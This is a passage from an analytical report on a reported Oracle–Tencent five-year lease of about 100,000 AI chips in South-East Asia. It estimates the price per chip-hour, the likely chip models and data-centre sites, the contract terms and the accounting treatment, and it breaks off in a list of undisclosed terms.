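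Rounding alone makes the second decimal place of the price meaningless. "About $7 billion" could mean anything from $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion, and "about 100,000" anything from 95,000 to 105,000, so the price could be anywhere from $1.41 to $1.80.

Two features of the deal would also make the real price higher than $1.60. The first is the upfront payment. Tencent could otherwise earn interest until 2031 on the money it pays in 2026, or use it to pay off debt, so paying $2.1 billion at the start costs it more than paying the same sum in instalments. Comparing the lease with an ordinary rental requires converting the upfront payment into equal instalments with the same present value.

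Suppose Tencent pays $2.1 billion on the first day and $0.98 billion at the end of each of the five years, and the interest rate is 8.65%. Nobody has reported the instalments or the rate, so both are assumptions. A payment due in n years is worth its amount divided by 1.0865ⁿ on the first day. The five instalments are then worth $3.85 billion on that day, and the whole contract is worth $5.95 billion.

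Without prepayment, five year-end payments of $1.515 billion each would be worth the same. They total $7.58 billion, or $1.73 per chip-hour, so the advance adds about 13 cents per chip-hour to the price. If Tencent paid monthly, the same method would give $1.71.

Late delivery could matter just as much. Oracle might have installed the chips in batches after the five-year term began. If they arrived six months late on average and Tencent still paid the full $7 billion, it would get an average of four and a half years of use from each chip. That is 3.94 billion chip-hours in total, at $1.78 per chip-hour. This assumes the lease ends on a fixed date; if the five years start separately for each batch, the price stays at $1.60. Dina wrote that the chips "sit in" Oracle's data centres, which suggests that at least some were already there, but no delivery schedule is public.

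| Assumption | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Reported terms as they stand | $1.60 |
| Adjusted for prepayment, 5% interest | $1.67 |
| Adjusted for prepayment, 8.65% interest | $1.73 |
| Adjusted for prepayment, 12% interest | $1.78 |
| Delivery six months late on average, fixed end date | $1.78 |
| Late delivery and prepayment at 8.65% | $1.92 |
| 80,000 chips instead of 100,000, no other adjustment | $2.00 |

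An error in the chip count would change the implied price more than either the prepayment or the delay would, so it matters whether the figure is "about" 100,000 or "as many as" 100,000.

### What other customers paid

On 5 October, Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, estimated that the lease was 43% cheaper per hour than the standard rental rate for Nvidia's H100, while rental prices were climbing. The H100 is an older Hopper chip than the H200 and has less memory. If Downing also started from $1.60, the standard H100 rate was about $2.80. Newer chips usually rent for more, so the discount would have been larger against an H200 or a Blackwell chip.

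The Datasection contracts for Tencent's earlier rental work out at roughly $3 per chip-hour for Blackwell chips, and probably more. The Oracle lease cost about half as much per chip-hour. Some of the difference may come from the three-year term in Japan, and some from the third party that acted as intermediary between Datasection and Tencent and presumably took a share.

Oracle's own prices would be the fairest comparison, and its contract with OpenAI gives a rough idea of them. OpenAI is to pay $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13,300 a year per kilowatt. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and its B200 server up to 14.3, or about 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At OpenAI's rate, an H200 would cost $1.94 an hour and a B200 $2.72. Cooling also uses some of the capacity, so the actual equivalent prices are somewhat higher. The comparison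 is also loose because OpenAI's contract starts in 2027 and will probably involve later chips.

| Comparison | Date of report | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Discount in the Tencent lease at $1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rental rate, from Downing's estimate | October 2026 | H100 | $2.80 | 43% |
| Tencent's rental from Datasection | December 2025 | Blackwell | about $3 | 47% |
| OpenAI's contract with Oracle, converted from its price per kilowatt | September 2025 | H200 | $1.94 | 18% |
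| OpenAI's contract with Oracle, converted from its price per kilowatt | September 2025 | B200 | $2.72 | 41% |

Only the first row is a market price from 2026, and all four figures are calculated rather than quoted. The gap is in the same direction in all four rows and is smallest for the H200.

The price of the hardware is a further check on the lease price. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install 36,000 B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia. *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (w.media, 2026) also mentions "500" units. Since 500 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would hold 36,000 chips, the $2.5 billion probably covers complete systems. That is about $69,000 per chip, almost exactly what Tencent was to pay Oracle per chip over five years.

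Discounted at 8.65%, Tencent's payments were worth about $59,500 per chip at the start of the lease, nearly $10,000 less than the price of the hardware. To recover the purchase price, Oracle would have had to get about $15,000 for each five-year-old chip in 2031, by selling it or renting it out again, and it would still have had to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. Oracle buys chips in enormous numbers and may pay less than Aolani did, but it would need a large discount to make a profit at $1.60.

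### Why the price might have been so low

Prepayment and Oracle's need for cash are the weakest explanations for the gap of $1.20 per chip-hour between the lease and Downing's H100 rate. At a rate of 8.65%, the prepayment accounts for 13 cents of the gap. A company that badly needs money might accept worse terms, but for the prepayment to explain the whole gap, Oracle would have had to value cash as if it were borrowing at more than 60% a year, far more than large companies with access to the bond market pay. Investors did not treat the lease as a rescue either. Oracle's shares barely moved the day after the news, Dina reported, citing Investor's Business Daily.

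The length of the lease explains more of the low price. Rents on a given chip tend to fall as better ones come out, so a fixed price for five years should be lower than today's price for a month or a year. Over five years, a flat $1.60 brings in about as much as a rent that starts at $2.80 and falls by 28% a year. That decline is steep but believable for AI chips, which Nvidia replaces with a new generation every year or two. However, rents on older chips were rising in 2026, and a provider that expected this to continue would not have agreed to such a low fixed price.

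The signing date weakens that objection. If Tencent signed in the spring, the companies agreed on the price before some of the increase Downing described, so comparing it with October rates makes the lease look like a better bargain than it was at signing. The size of this effect depends on how fast rents rose in between.

Tencent could also expect a discount for volume, because one tenant for 100,000 chips spares the provider the work of finding hundreds of small ones and the risk of empty racks. The OpenAI contract suggests that volume was not decisive. It is more than 40 times as large and still seems to have cost more per chip. (Oracle may have charged OpenAI extra for a different reason, since OpenAI was relying on future growth to pay its bills and Tencent already had the cash.)

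Political risk may also have affected the price, though it is hard to tell in which direction. Tencent was paying $2.1 billion in advance for the use of American chips that it could lose if Washington changed the rules, so it could reasonably have asked for a lower rent. Oracle, as the lessor, faced the same risk and could have asked for a higher one.

The estimate may be wrong, but ordinary imprecision would not explain the gap between it and $2.80 per chip-hour. At that price, a lease of 100,000 chips would be worth $12.3 billion rather than $7 billion, and $7 billion would cover only about 57,000 chips. Errors of that size are possible if the $7 billion was only a minimum commitment, or if 100,000 was the most chips Tencent could request.

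The remaining possible explanation is the age of the chips. If they were Hopper chips, the long term, the prepayment and an early signing could together plausibly explain the low price. Those factors would not be enough for new Blackwell chips unless Oracle bought the hardware for far less than Aolani did or was willing to lose money. Either many of the chips were older than the phrase "advanced AI chips" suggests, or at least one of the report's two main figures was far from correct.

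## Which chips and which data centres

No report on the lease names the chip model, the data centres or the countries. Downing and Patrizio noted in October that neither company had said which chips Tencent was renting. Dina relays only that there were several data centres, all in South-East Asia.

The lease was most likely for Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Indonesia or both. Oracle rents out only a few kinds of chip that fit the description, and in 2026 its public cloud had data centres in just three South-East Asian countries. It is harder to tell which generation the chips were.

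### The chips Oracle could offer

In 2026 Oracle rented out Nvidia chips from the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and the Blackwell generation (B200 and B300). It also offered the MI300X and MI355X from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. The table gives the makers' specifications, rounded. Speed is in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The last column shows how, from January 2026, BIS treated applications to ship each chip to China.

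| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Speed | Applications to ship to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 989 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4,800 | 989 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 | 8,000 | 2,250 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8,000 | 2,250 | Presumption of denial |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | 5,300 | 1,307 | Case-by-case review |
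| AMD MI355X | 288 | 8,000 | 2,500 | Presumption of denial |

The MI300X only just qualifies for case-by-case review, because its performance score is about 20,900 (1,307 × 16) and the limit is 21,000. In practice, Oracle could have installed any of the six chips in Malaysia without a licence, so the export rules do not eliminate any of them.

How much computing power Tencent was getting depends heavily on the chip. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H200, so 100,000 B200s could in principle do the work of nearly 230,000 H200s.

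Oracle was also due to receive two newer types of chip in the second half of 2026, Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI450. Neither is a strong candidate for the lease, because Tencent probably signed in the first half of the year and the price was low even for older chips. Oracle's first planned batch of MI450s was only 50,000, half the number in the lease.

Patrizio cautioned that the chips might not be Nvidia's, since Oracle also offers AMD's. Nothing rules AMD out, but public information about Oracle's sites in the region suggests Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's Indonesian site uses Nvidia chips. In an Oracle press release about its Malaysian cloud region, an Nvidia director said customers there would get access to Nvidia's computing platform. InfoQuest, summarising the Financial Times, also mentioned Nvidia, but only to explain why Chinese companies in general rent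 chips abroad.

### What "not available in China" could mean

The first reports described the chips only as "advanced" and not available in China. Blackwell chips fit this description, because the US government did not let Nvidia sell them there.

The H200 could fit as well. Deliveries to China began only in August 2026, probably after Tencent had signed the lease. The H200 was available there by 30 September, but a reporter might reasonably have ignored Tencent's roughly 10,000 H200s when writing about a lease of ten times as many chips.

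After the cancellation, Stan wrote that rules set by both Washington and Beijing kept the chips out of China. That description fits both Blackwell chips and H200s, because Washington's ban was enough by itself to keep out Blackwell chips and Beijing's purchase limits kept out most H200s. It mainly excludes products that Chinese companies were allowed to buy, such as the RTX PRO 5500.

### What the price adds

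At about $1.60 per chip-hour, the lease looks too cheap for new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Oracle's Indonesian site at $2.7 billion. The site holds roughly 33,000 Blackwell chips (calculated below), so the cost is about $81,000 per chip, including the buildings and power equipment. Tencent was to pay $70,000 per chip over five years, which would not have covered the cost of a site like that, even before electricity.

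But the age of Oracle's data centres suggests that at least some of the chips were Blackwells. Its Indonesian region and both of its Malaysian ones opened in 2025 or 2026, when Nvidia was mostly selling Blackwell chips to cloud companies. If the whole lease was for Hopper chips, Oracle needed 100,000 of them in South-East Asia, and no published estimate gives it close to that many. Oracle might have had some coming free from older contracts, though nobody has reported this.

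A mixture of the two generations would be consistent with a lease spread over several sites, and would partly explain the low price. The price alone cannot establish which chips the lease covered, because a large error in either of the reported figures used to calculate it would make Blackwell chips plausible again.

### Oracle's data centres in South-East Asia

Oracle's *Public Cloud Regions* list showed four live cloud regions in South-East Asia in August 2026: two in Singapore, one on the Indonesian island of Batam and one in Kulai, in the Malaysian state of Johor. The list omits a second Kulai region, which Oracle's *New Region in Kulai, Malaysia* (2026) announced on 2 February and *Malaysia West 2 (Kulai) region availability* (2026) confirms. In April Oracle added Lustre, a file system that can supply data to thousands of processors at once, to the second region. Lustre would suit AI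 training, but it has many other uses.

Batam, Singapore and Johor lie within about 100 kilometres of one another. Oracle usually rents buildings in the area from specialist landlords and fills them with its own computers.

| Location | Oracle region | Opened | Building owner | Published power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | October 2021 | Not found | Not found |
| Singapore | Singapore West | June 2024 | Not found | Not found |
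| Batam, Indonesia | Indonesia North | May 2025, enlarged April 2026 | DayOne | 72 megawatts for computing equipment |
| Kulai, Malaysia | Malaysia West | Between July 2025 and August 2026 | Not confirmed | Not found |
| Kulai, Malaysia | Malaysia West 2 | February 2026 | Not confirmed | Not found |
| Sedenak Tech Park, Kulai | Not stated | Not found | Yondr, with a sale to Vantage planned | 300 megawatts for the whole campus |

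The last row may overlap with the two above it because Sedenak Tech Park is in Kulai. The Singapore dates come from an older copy of Oracle's *Public Cloud Regions* and a release note by Oracle (2024).

Oracle's public list has no region in Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines or any other South-East Asian country. Oracle could still have private facilities there, because the list covers only regions open to ordinary customers. In Vietnam, however, it would have needed an export licence for the chips, unlike in Indonesia, Malaysia or Singapore.

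Batam is the best documented of the sites. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle would lease data centres in Nongsa Digital Park from DayOne, a Singapore company. Oracle was to be the only tenant on plots that could support at least 120 megawatts. DayOne grew out of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, and its largest customer was ByteDance, followed by Oracle, according to Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025).

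Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) combines satellite images with company statements to estimate the capacity of Oracle's data centres in Batam and identify their chips. Two buildings with 33 megawatts of power for computing equipment were running by 15 May 2025, and a third brought the total to 72 megawatts by 17 April 2026. Epoch AI believes the chips are B200s and B300s.

It puts their combined computing power at 84,000 "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI treats each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, so that is about 33,000 actual chips. Batam could have supplied at most a third of the 100,000 chips in Tencent's lease, and only if Oracle had no other customers there.

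Oracle pledged $6.5 billion for a cloud region that *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025), a survey by the data-centre research firm DC Byte, places in Johor. Oracle is also a tenant of the developer Yondr in Sedenak Tech Park. Mingtiandi's *Vantage Set to Buy Yondr’s Oracle-Leased Malaysia Data Centre* puts that campus at 300 megawatts and quotes a DC Byte analyst who described the lease as one of the largest of its kind in the area. It is unclear how much of the campus Oracle had leased, or how much was running by September 2026.

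*Malaysia's data center boom*, in Nikkei Asia, reported that Tencent was setting up in the same park as Oracle and ByteDance. Tencent would therefore have had staff or contractors nearby, but it could rent chips over a network without them.

Oracle has been in Singapore longest, but a large share of the leased chips is unlikely to have been there, because the city-state rations electricity and land for data centres. DC Byte records that the country's regulator promised at least 300 megawatts of extra capacity for the whole industry in the near term, and had provisionally awarded 80 megawatts to four earlier applicants. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have used more than half of the 300 megawatts.

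### How much power 100,000 chips need

A data centre's power capacity limits how many chips it can hold. The maximum power rating of a complete server gives a better estimate of that limit than the rating of the chips alone, because the server's ordinary processors, fans and network cards also draw power. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 and H200 servers at 10.2 kilowatts and its eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts.

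Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI finds that a site's total power is 20% to 50% higher than the power of its computing equipment. For the 99 sites it covers, the average is about 30%. With that allowance:

H100 or H200: 10.2 kilowatts ÷ 8 × 100,000 × 1.3 = 166 megawatts

B200: 14.3 kilowatts ÷ 8 × 100,000 × 1.3 = 232 megawatts

At 20% and 50%, the Hopper chips would need 153 to 191 megawatts and the B200 chips 215 to 268. Average use would be lower, since Epoch AI puts typical consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, but the operator has to build for the maximum.

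These figures may be slightly low because they leave out separate storage and the network switches that connect the servers. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 19 megawatts for computing equipment at a Microsoft site with 12,963 H100s, or 1.47 kilowatts per chip, and 42 megawatts at a site in Norway with 20,096 B200s, or 2.09 kilowatts per chip. Both are about 15% above the server ratings. Epoch AI often works out the number of chips from the power available, so these are not independent measurements.

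Most published power figures for the sites cover only computing equipment, so a fair comparison leaves out cooling. Excluding power for cooling, 100,000 Hopper chips need 128 to 147 megawatts and 100,000 B200s need 179 to 209.

### Whether one site could hold the whole order

Batam could not power the whole order. Its 72 megawatts would cover about half of it if the chips were Hoppers and 34% to 40% if they were B200s. Oracle's plots there could support more capacity than Epoch AI has counted, but even the full 120 megawatts that Bloomberg reported would not be enough.

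In theory, the Yondr campus could hold the whole order. If the 300 megawatts include cooling, about 230 remain for computing equipment, enough for 100,000 chips of either generation. Oracle would have needed most of the campus to be finished and free of other customers.

Another Johor campus is large enough, but nobody has shown that Oracle uses it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has 473 megawatts for computing equipment, with H100 and B300 chips whose owner is unknown. Epoch AI expected the last four buildings to be running by 2 October 2026, adding 233 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 B300s. The size and date fit the Tencent lease well, and Oracle is one of DayOne's largest customers, but ByteDance is a larger one and could fill those buildings itself.

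The reference to "several" data centres suggests that Oracle planned to divide the chips. For example, Tencent could have had all 33,000 chips in Batam and another 67,000 in Johor, where those 67,000 would have needed about 140 megawatts. That split would have suited several smaller training runs better than one very large one.

### Whether the chips were installed

There is no public evidence that Tencent used any of the chips before Oracle cancelled the lease. It is also unclear how many Oracle had installed.

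The press accounts are inconsistent about whether the chips had been installed. Dina wrote on 2 October that the chips "sit in" Oracle's data centres, and Patrizio wrote a week later that Oracle had deployed them. Yet Patrizio also thought that Tencent's upfront payment would help Oracle pay for building the infrastructure, and wrote as if Oracle had yet to choose between Nvidia and AMD. After the cancellation, Stan wrote that the lease "would have let" Tencent use the chips, which suggests that Tencent had not started using them. None of the three appears to have had independent information about the installation, so their choice of tense is weak evidence.

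Oracle had AI chips running in the region. The third building in Batam opened in April 2026, close to the likely signing date, and has room for about 17,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI dates the opening partly from a DayOne video that shows the cooling fans running. But Epoch AI names no customer for the site, and running fans do not show who is renting the chips.

Tencent's accounts do not show whether any second-quarter payment to Oracle was for chips already running or for chips due months later. But Tencent classed its payments for computing as prepayments, which makes later delivery somewhat more likely for at least part of the order.

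## How renting the chips differed from buying them

A company that wants 100,000 AI chips for five years can buy them, lease them as equipment or rent them from a cloud provider. The contracts differ in who holds the machines, who can take them away and who loses money as they age. The company's engineers might hardly notice the difference, because in each case they log in over a network and start training runs.

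### Sale, equipment lease and cloud rental

In a sale, the buyer pays the full price for the chips and has to find a building, electricity and technicians to run them. If a much better chip comes out a year later, the buyer bears the loss in value.

In an equipment lease, a leasing company buys machines and hands them over to a customer for a fixed term. Airlines get many of their aircraft this way. The customer runs the machines on its own premises as if it owned them. If the customer stops paying, the leasing company can demand the machines back, but it has to collect them, possibly with a court order in a foreign country.

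In a cloud rental, the machines never leave the provider. It can end the customer's access within minutes by disabling its accounts.

| | Sale | Equipment lease | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the chips | Customer | Leasing company | Cloud provider |
| Imports them | Usually the customer | Customer or leasing company | Cloud provider |
| Houses and powers them | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider, often in a landlord's building |
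| Repairs them | Customer, once the warranty ends | Usually the customer | Cloud provider |
| Can switch them off | Customer | Customer, though the leasing company can repossess them | Cloud provider, and the customer for its own work |
| Loses money as they age | Customer | Customer during the term, leasing company afterwards | Customer during the term, cloud provider afterwards |

The last row assumes a fixed rent. A customer that pays by the hour can leave when newer chips make the old ones poor value, but Tencent reportedly committed for five years. If market rents started at $2.80 per chip-hour and fell by 28% a year, they would be about $0.75 by the fifth year, while Tencent would still be paying $1.60. Oracle's risk would begin in 2031, when it got back 100,000 five-year-old chips.

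The reported deal was a cloud rental. Patrizio described it as access to chips in Oracle's data centres. Newspapers called it a "lease", which is understandable because a fixed number of chips, a five-year term and a large advance payment are all more typical of equipment leasing than of ordinary cloud computing. But no report says that Tencent would take possession of the machines, and possession mattered most under the export rules.

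Oracle also uses an arrangement between a sale and a rental. In its results for the year to May, Oracle (2026) told investors that some large AI customers had paid in advance for the chips it would buy, while others had bought chips themselves and supplied them to Oracle. Customers that supply chips still own them, and Oracle provides the building, power and network. Tencent could not realistically have supplied advanced chips, because it would have needed a licence to buy them, so it could only help to pay for chips that Oracle owned.

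### What the customer controls

Oracle sells GPU capacity as a separate category of cloud service, alongside storage and networking. It rents out its eight-chip Nvidia servers as "bare metal", meaning one customer gets the whole server. For training AI models, Oracle connects many of these servers over a fast network.

The customer chooses the operating system, installs its own programs, manages its engineers' accounts, and decides which models to train and when each chip runs. Under Oracle's standard *Cloud Services Agreement*, the customer keeps all rights in its "content", including any software and data it puts on the service. Oracle keeps the hardware and the rights in the service, and it controls the network and entry to the building.

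Oracle monitors its services for faults, security threats and illegal use. But according to the agreement, it does not monitor the customer's own software, so it would not ordinarily have learned what Tencent's models were for.

Under Oracle's hosting policies, a customer's data stays in the region the customer has chosen. Oracle has no data centres in China, according to the same policies. The rule covers only where Oracle stores the data, so Tencent's engineers could still copy a finished model to Shenzhen.

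A cloud order can turn into a sale in one case, when it includes a "Hardware Device", a machine that Oracle delivers for use with the service. The customer owns the machine on delivery unless the order provides otherwise. Servers that stay in Oracle's data centre are not delivered, so this clause would not have given Tencent ownership of any chips.

### Oracle's standard terms

Tencent's contract is not public, but Oracle publishes its standard terms. An Oracle cloud contract consists of a general agreement, an order with the details of the deal, and policies on how Oracle delivers the service. If the order and the agreement conflict, the order normally takes precedence. The following clauses come from the June 2023 version of the agreement that Oracle's Bahamas subsidiary uses. A customer spending $7 billion would have negotiated, so any of them may have been different for Tencent.

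Oracle and the customer each agree to comply with US export laws and any relevant local ones. The customer also promises not to illegally export anything that results from the service, which would cover a trained model. It is "solely responsible" for managing user accounts in different countries and for moving its content across borders. Between the two companies, a login from Shenzhen would therefore be Tencent's responsibility, but this would not protect Oracle if BIS accused Oracle itself of breaking the rules.

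Oracle can suspend a customer's access if it believes the customer is using the service illegally, threatening its security, breaking the acceptable use policy or giving false payment details. Suspension "shall not excuse You from Your payment obligations". A government request is not one of the listed grounds, though a new law could give Oracle grounds by making the customer's use illegal.

**Termination.** Under the contract, an order is "non-cancelable and the sums paid nonrefundable" once placed, with exceptions elsewhere in the contract. Neither side can leave simply by changing its mind, but either can terminate if the other commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 30 days of written notice. If Oracle terminates over the customer's breach, the customer must pay "all sums remaining unpaid for the terminated order(s)". At the start of Tencent's term, that could have been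 as much as $4.9 billion.

Neither company is liable for a failure caused by government restrictions outside its control, including "the denial or cancelation of any export, import or other license". If the problem lasts more than 30 days, either company can cancel the services not yet performed.

That last clause would clearly apply if BIS introduced a licence requirement and then refused the licence. It is less clear whether it would cover informal pressure from officials. Oracle could argue that the pressure was an event outside its reasonable control, and Tencent could answer that Oracle was still free to refuse.

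It is also unclear whether the clause entitles the customer to a refund. It does not mention one, and it preserves the customer's "obligation to pay for the Services". Other parts of the agreement provide for refunds of unused prepaid fees, for instance when Oracle cannot fix a defective service or a patent dispute forces it to withdraw one. A customer that had prepaid $2.1 billion would have had good reason to get a similar promise for government restrictions written into its order.

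Another standard clause conflicts with Tencent's plans. The customer may use the service only for its internal business, and may not resell it or use it to build products that compete with Oracle's. Tencent Cloud competes with Oracle, and Tencent's executives had said the company might eventually rent out spare capacity. Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), its third-quarter results, attributed faster cloud growth partly to a decision to allocate more computing power to GPU rental. Tencent would have needed an exception in its order before it could rent out Oracle's chips.

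### Whether the contract contained a lease

Accounting standards have their own definition of a lease, regardless of what the contract or the newspapers call the arrangement. Tencent reports under the international standard, IFRS 16. Oracle uses the American standard, ASC 842, which has nearly the same test. According to KPMG's guide (2026), the customer must assess whether each new contract is a lease, and the result determines whether the arrangement goes on the customer's balance sheet.

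Under IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if the customer pays to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time. BDO's *Topic 207* splits control into a right to substantially all the economic benefits of the asset and a right to direct its use. Whether a contract for a chip cluster contains a lease therefore depends on whether it covers identified chips and whether the customer holds both rights.

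1. *Is there an identified asset?* The contract can name particular servers, but it does not have to. Grant Thornton's *Insights into IFRS 16* gives the example of batteries for electric buses. Even if the contract does not specify which battery the customer will get, the battery becomes an identified asset once the supplier installs it in a bus. Servers could become identified assets in the same way when Oracle assigns them to Tencent.

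2. *Can the supplier substitute another asset?* If the supplier can do this in practice throughout the term, and would benefit from it, there is no lease. Replacing a broken server does not count, because the standard disregards substitution for repairs.

3. *Does the customer get the benefits and direct the use?* IFRS Community's *Identifying a Lease (IFRS 16)* explains that directing the use means deciding how and for what purpose the asset is used. The supplier can still operate and maintain it.

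If Oracle gave Tencent its own cluster of 33,000 chips in Batam for five years, Tencent would have all of the chips' output and decide what they worked on. Oracle could in theory move Tencent to another cluster, but this would interrupt training and cost a great deal, and Oracle would gain little. It might not have another cluster to offer. HLB's *IFRS16 leases a guide* (2022) describes a supplier with several drilling rigs, only one of which is free in the region where the customer needs it. That rig is an identified asset even if the contract does not name it. A contract for a dedicated cluster would therefore probably be a lease.

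A shared pool gives the opposite result. Suppose Oracle had 150,000 similar chips in the region and promised Tencent the use of any 100,000 of them, moving work between servers as it suited Oracle. The IFRS Foundation's illustrative examples include a railway company that carries a customer's goods in cars from a large pool. The company can use any suitable car for each journey, so the contract contains no lease of the cars. Tencent's share of the pool would not be an identified asset either, because BDO notes that part of an asset's capacity counts only if it is physically distinct. (A customer entitled to nearly all of the pool could be an exception.)

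A real contract could easily fall between these cases. Oracle might reserve whole buildings for Tencent but keep the right to move Tencent elsewhere, or dedicate the servers to Tencent but share the storage among customers. The use of bare-metal servers doesn't show which case applies, because a customer can have a whole server to itself today and a different one next month.

The two companies could also account for the deal differently. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026) applies ASC 606, the American rules on revenue from customers, to all its cloud contracts, and mentions ASC 842 for property and equipment that Oracle itself leases. That suggests Oracle would have recorded the Tencent deal as a service. But American rules let a supplier combine a lease with related services and account for both as a service if the services predominate, so Oracle's policy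 doesn't rule out that Tencent was using identified machines.

### The advance payment in each company's accounts

Tencent's accounting is simplest if the contract was a service. When Tencent paid the $2.1 billion, its cash fell and its prepayments, an asset, rose by the same amount. The payment was 14.3 billion yuan at the exchange rate Tencent (2026) used for the quarter. The asset shrinks as Oracle provides the service. Over five years, this would add $420 million a year to Tencent's expenses, on top of the $980 million a year still to be paid, for a total of $1.4 billion a year.

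If the contract was a lease, Tencent would record a "right-of-use" asset once Oracle made the chips available, valued at the advance plus the present value of the later instalments. With five equal year-end instalments and an interest rate between 5% and 8.65%, the asset would be worth $5.9 billion to $6.3 billion, or more than 40 billion yuan. Tencent would also record a debt of at least 26 billion yuan for the instalments.

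No 40 billion yuan lease appears in Tencent's accounts. In its second-quarter results, Tencent (2026) reported right-of-use assets of 17.7 billion yuan at the end of June, up from 17.4 billion six months earlier. A 40 billion yuan lease would also add about 2 billion yuan a quarter to the depreciation of these assets, but the next quarter's results show an increase of only 0.1 billion, from 1.6 billion to 1.7 billion. So Tencent either treated the deal as a service or had not received most of the chips by September. It is unclear from the accounts which is true, because a lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins.

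Tencent deducted its computing prepayments from operating cash flow, while companies normally record payments for their own servers as investment. This is a small clue that Tencent was paying for a service. It suggests that much of the 51.4 billion yuan went on capacity that other companies would own, though the figure covers all of Tencent's suppliers.

Whether payments are treated as a lease or a service affects how profitable Tencent looks. Investors often judge companies by EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Service payments reduce EBITDA, but lease costs mostly don't, because they appear mainly as depreciation and interest. For the Oracle deal, the difference would have been about 9.5 billion yuan a year. The treatment has less effect on free cash flow, because Tencent subtracts lease payments from that too.

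Oracle records the advance as a liability called deferred revenue, because it has not yet earned the money, and turns it into revenue as it provides the service. Under its accounting policy, Oracle also treats a large advance as a loan from the customer and records interest on it, because it would have held part of the money for years. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, Oracle would report about $7.3 billion of revenue over the five years and $0.3 billion of interest expense, which leaves the $7 billion that Tencent paid.

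Such advance payments were new for Oracle, which received $4.6 billion of them in the year to 31 May 2026 and none in the two years before. Oracle does not name the customers, but if Tencent paid its $2.1 billion in April or May, that would be almost half of the total. A payment in June would count towards Oracle's next financial year.

### What each side gained and risked by prepaying

Oracle could use a customer's advance to buy chips without borrowing or selling shares. It needed to because its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in the year to May, even as it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity. Oracle said customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. That total measures parts of contracts, so it is not comparable with the $4.6 billion of cash received.

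The effect grew over the summer. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle spent $28.45 billion on long-lived assets in the quarter to August, or $17.97 billion after customer prepayments, so customers covered about $10.5 billion. Oracle (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $5 billion for the quarter. If all the prepayments counted towards operating cash flow, as money from customers normally does, free cash flow without them would have been about minus $15.5 billion.

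If the chips were new, Tencent's advance would have covered only part of their cost. It came to $21,000 per chip, while ByteDance's B200 systems in Malaysia cost about $69,000 per chip. At that price, Oracle would have had to find the other $48,000 per chip itself, or $4.8 billion for the whole order. By contrast, Oracle had said in March that most of the recent growth in its order book came from AI contracts for which it did not expect to raise extra money. If Oracle already owned the chips and was renting them out for a second time, it could have spent the advance on something else.

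The advance also protected Oracle if Tencent stopped paying, because Oracle would have kept both the money and the machines. But Oracle could still lose a very large tenant. Oracle says in its accounting policies that the return on its data centres depends on key customers meeting their obligations, and that it might have to reassess the value of those assets if they don't. In the autumn of 2026 this risk was probably modest for AI chips. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers between the end of May and early September and said that demand was still growing faster than supply, so it would have had a good chance of finding someone else to take 100,000.

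Paying in advance gave Tencent a place in the queue and perhaps a lower price, but it also made Tencent Oracle's creditor. If Oracle used up the advance evenly, $1.68 billion would still be outstanding after one year and $1.26 billion after two. Unless Tencent had negotiated security, such as a bank guarantee, it would have had only Oracle's promise to provide the service or return the money.

Under Oracle's standard terms, that promise might not have covered the full amount. They limit Oracle's total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the problem arose. In the first year, this would include the $2.1 billion advance. After 18 months, with equal year-end instalments, the limit would be only $980 million, while $1.47 billion of the advance would remain unused. Lawyers would have to determine whether the limit applies to a refund at all, and that uncertainty gave Tencent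 another reason to negotiate a separate clause.

A refund would not have covered Tencent's whole loss either, because it would have had to replace the capacity in a tight market. At Downing's implied rate of $2.80 an hour for an H100, renting 100,000 chips elsewhere would have cost about $1.05 billion a year more than the Oracle deal, if that many were available. Tencent also had less money to spare than its size suggests. Its cash exceeded its debts by 147 billion yuan at the end of March, but by the end of September its debts were 14 billion yuan larger than its cash.

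Paying monthly would have reduced these risks, but a provider with other customers willing to prepay had little reason to accept that. Paying in advance made the most sense for Tencent if it expected the rules to stay the same or had a good refund clause.

### The terms that remain undisclosed

Several missing terms would change the analysis above.

- **The companies that signed.** The standard agreement exists in versions for different Oracle subsidiaries, including Oracle's Australian one, and older versions name those in Hong Kong and Singapore. The subsidiary that signed would owe any refund, and the choice can also determine the governing law. Under the Bahamas version, disputes go to confidential arbitration in Miami, so a fight over the advance might never become public. Tencent could also have signed through a subsidiary.

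- **Any intermediary.** Tencent dealt with Datasection in Japan through a third party, but no report mentions one in the Oracle deal. If there was one, Tencent might have paid the advance to it and would have had to recover the money from it.

- **Dedicated or shared machines.** Besides deciding the accounting, this affects how easily BIS could have argued that the chips were "for" Tencent.

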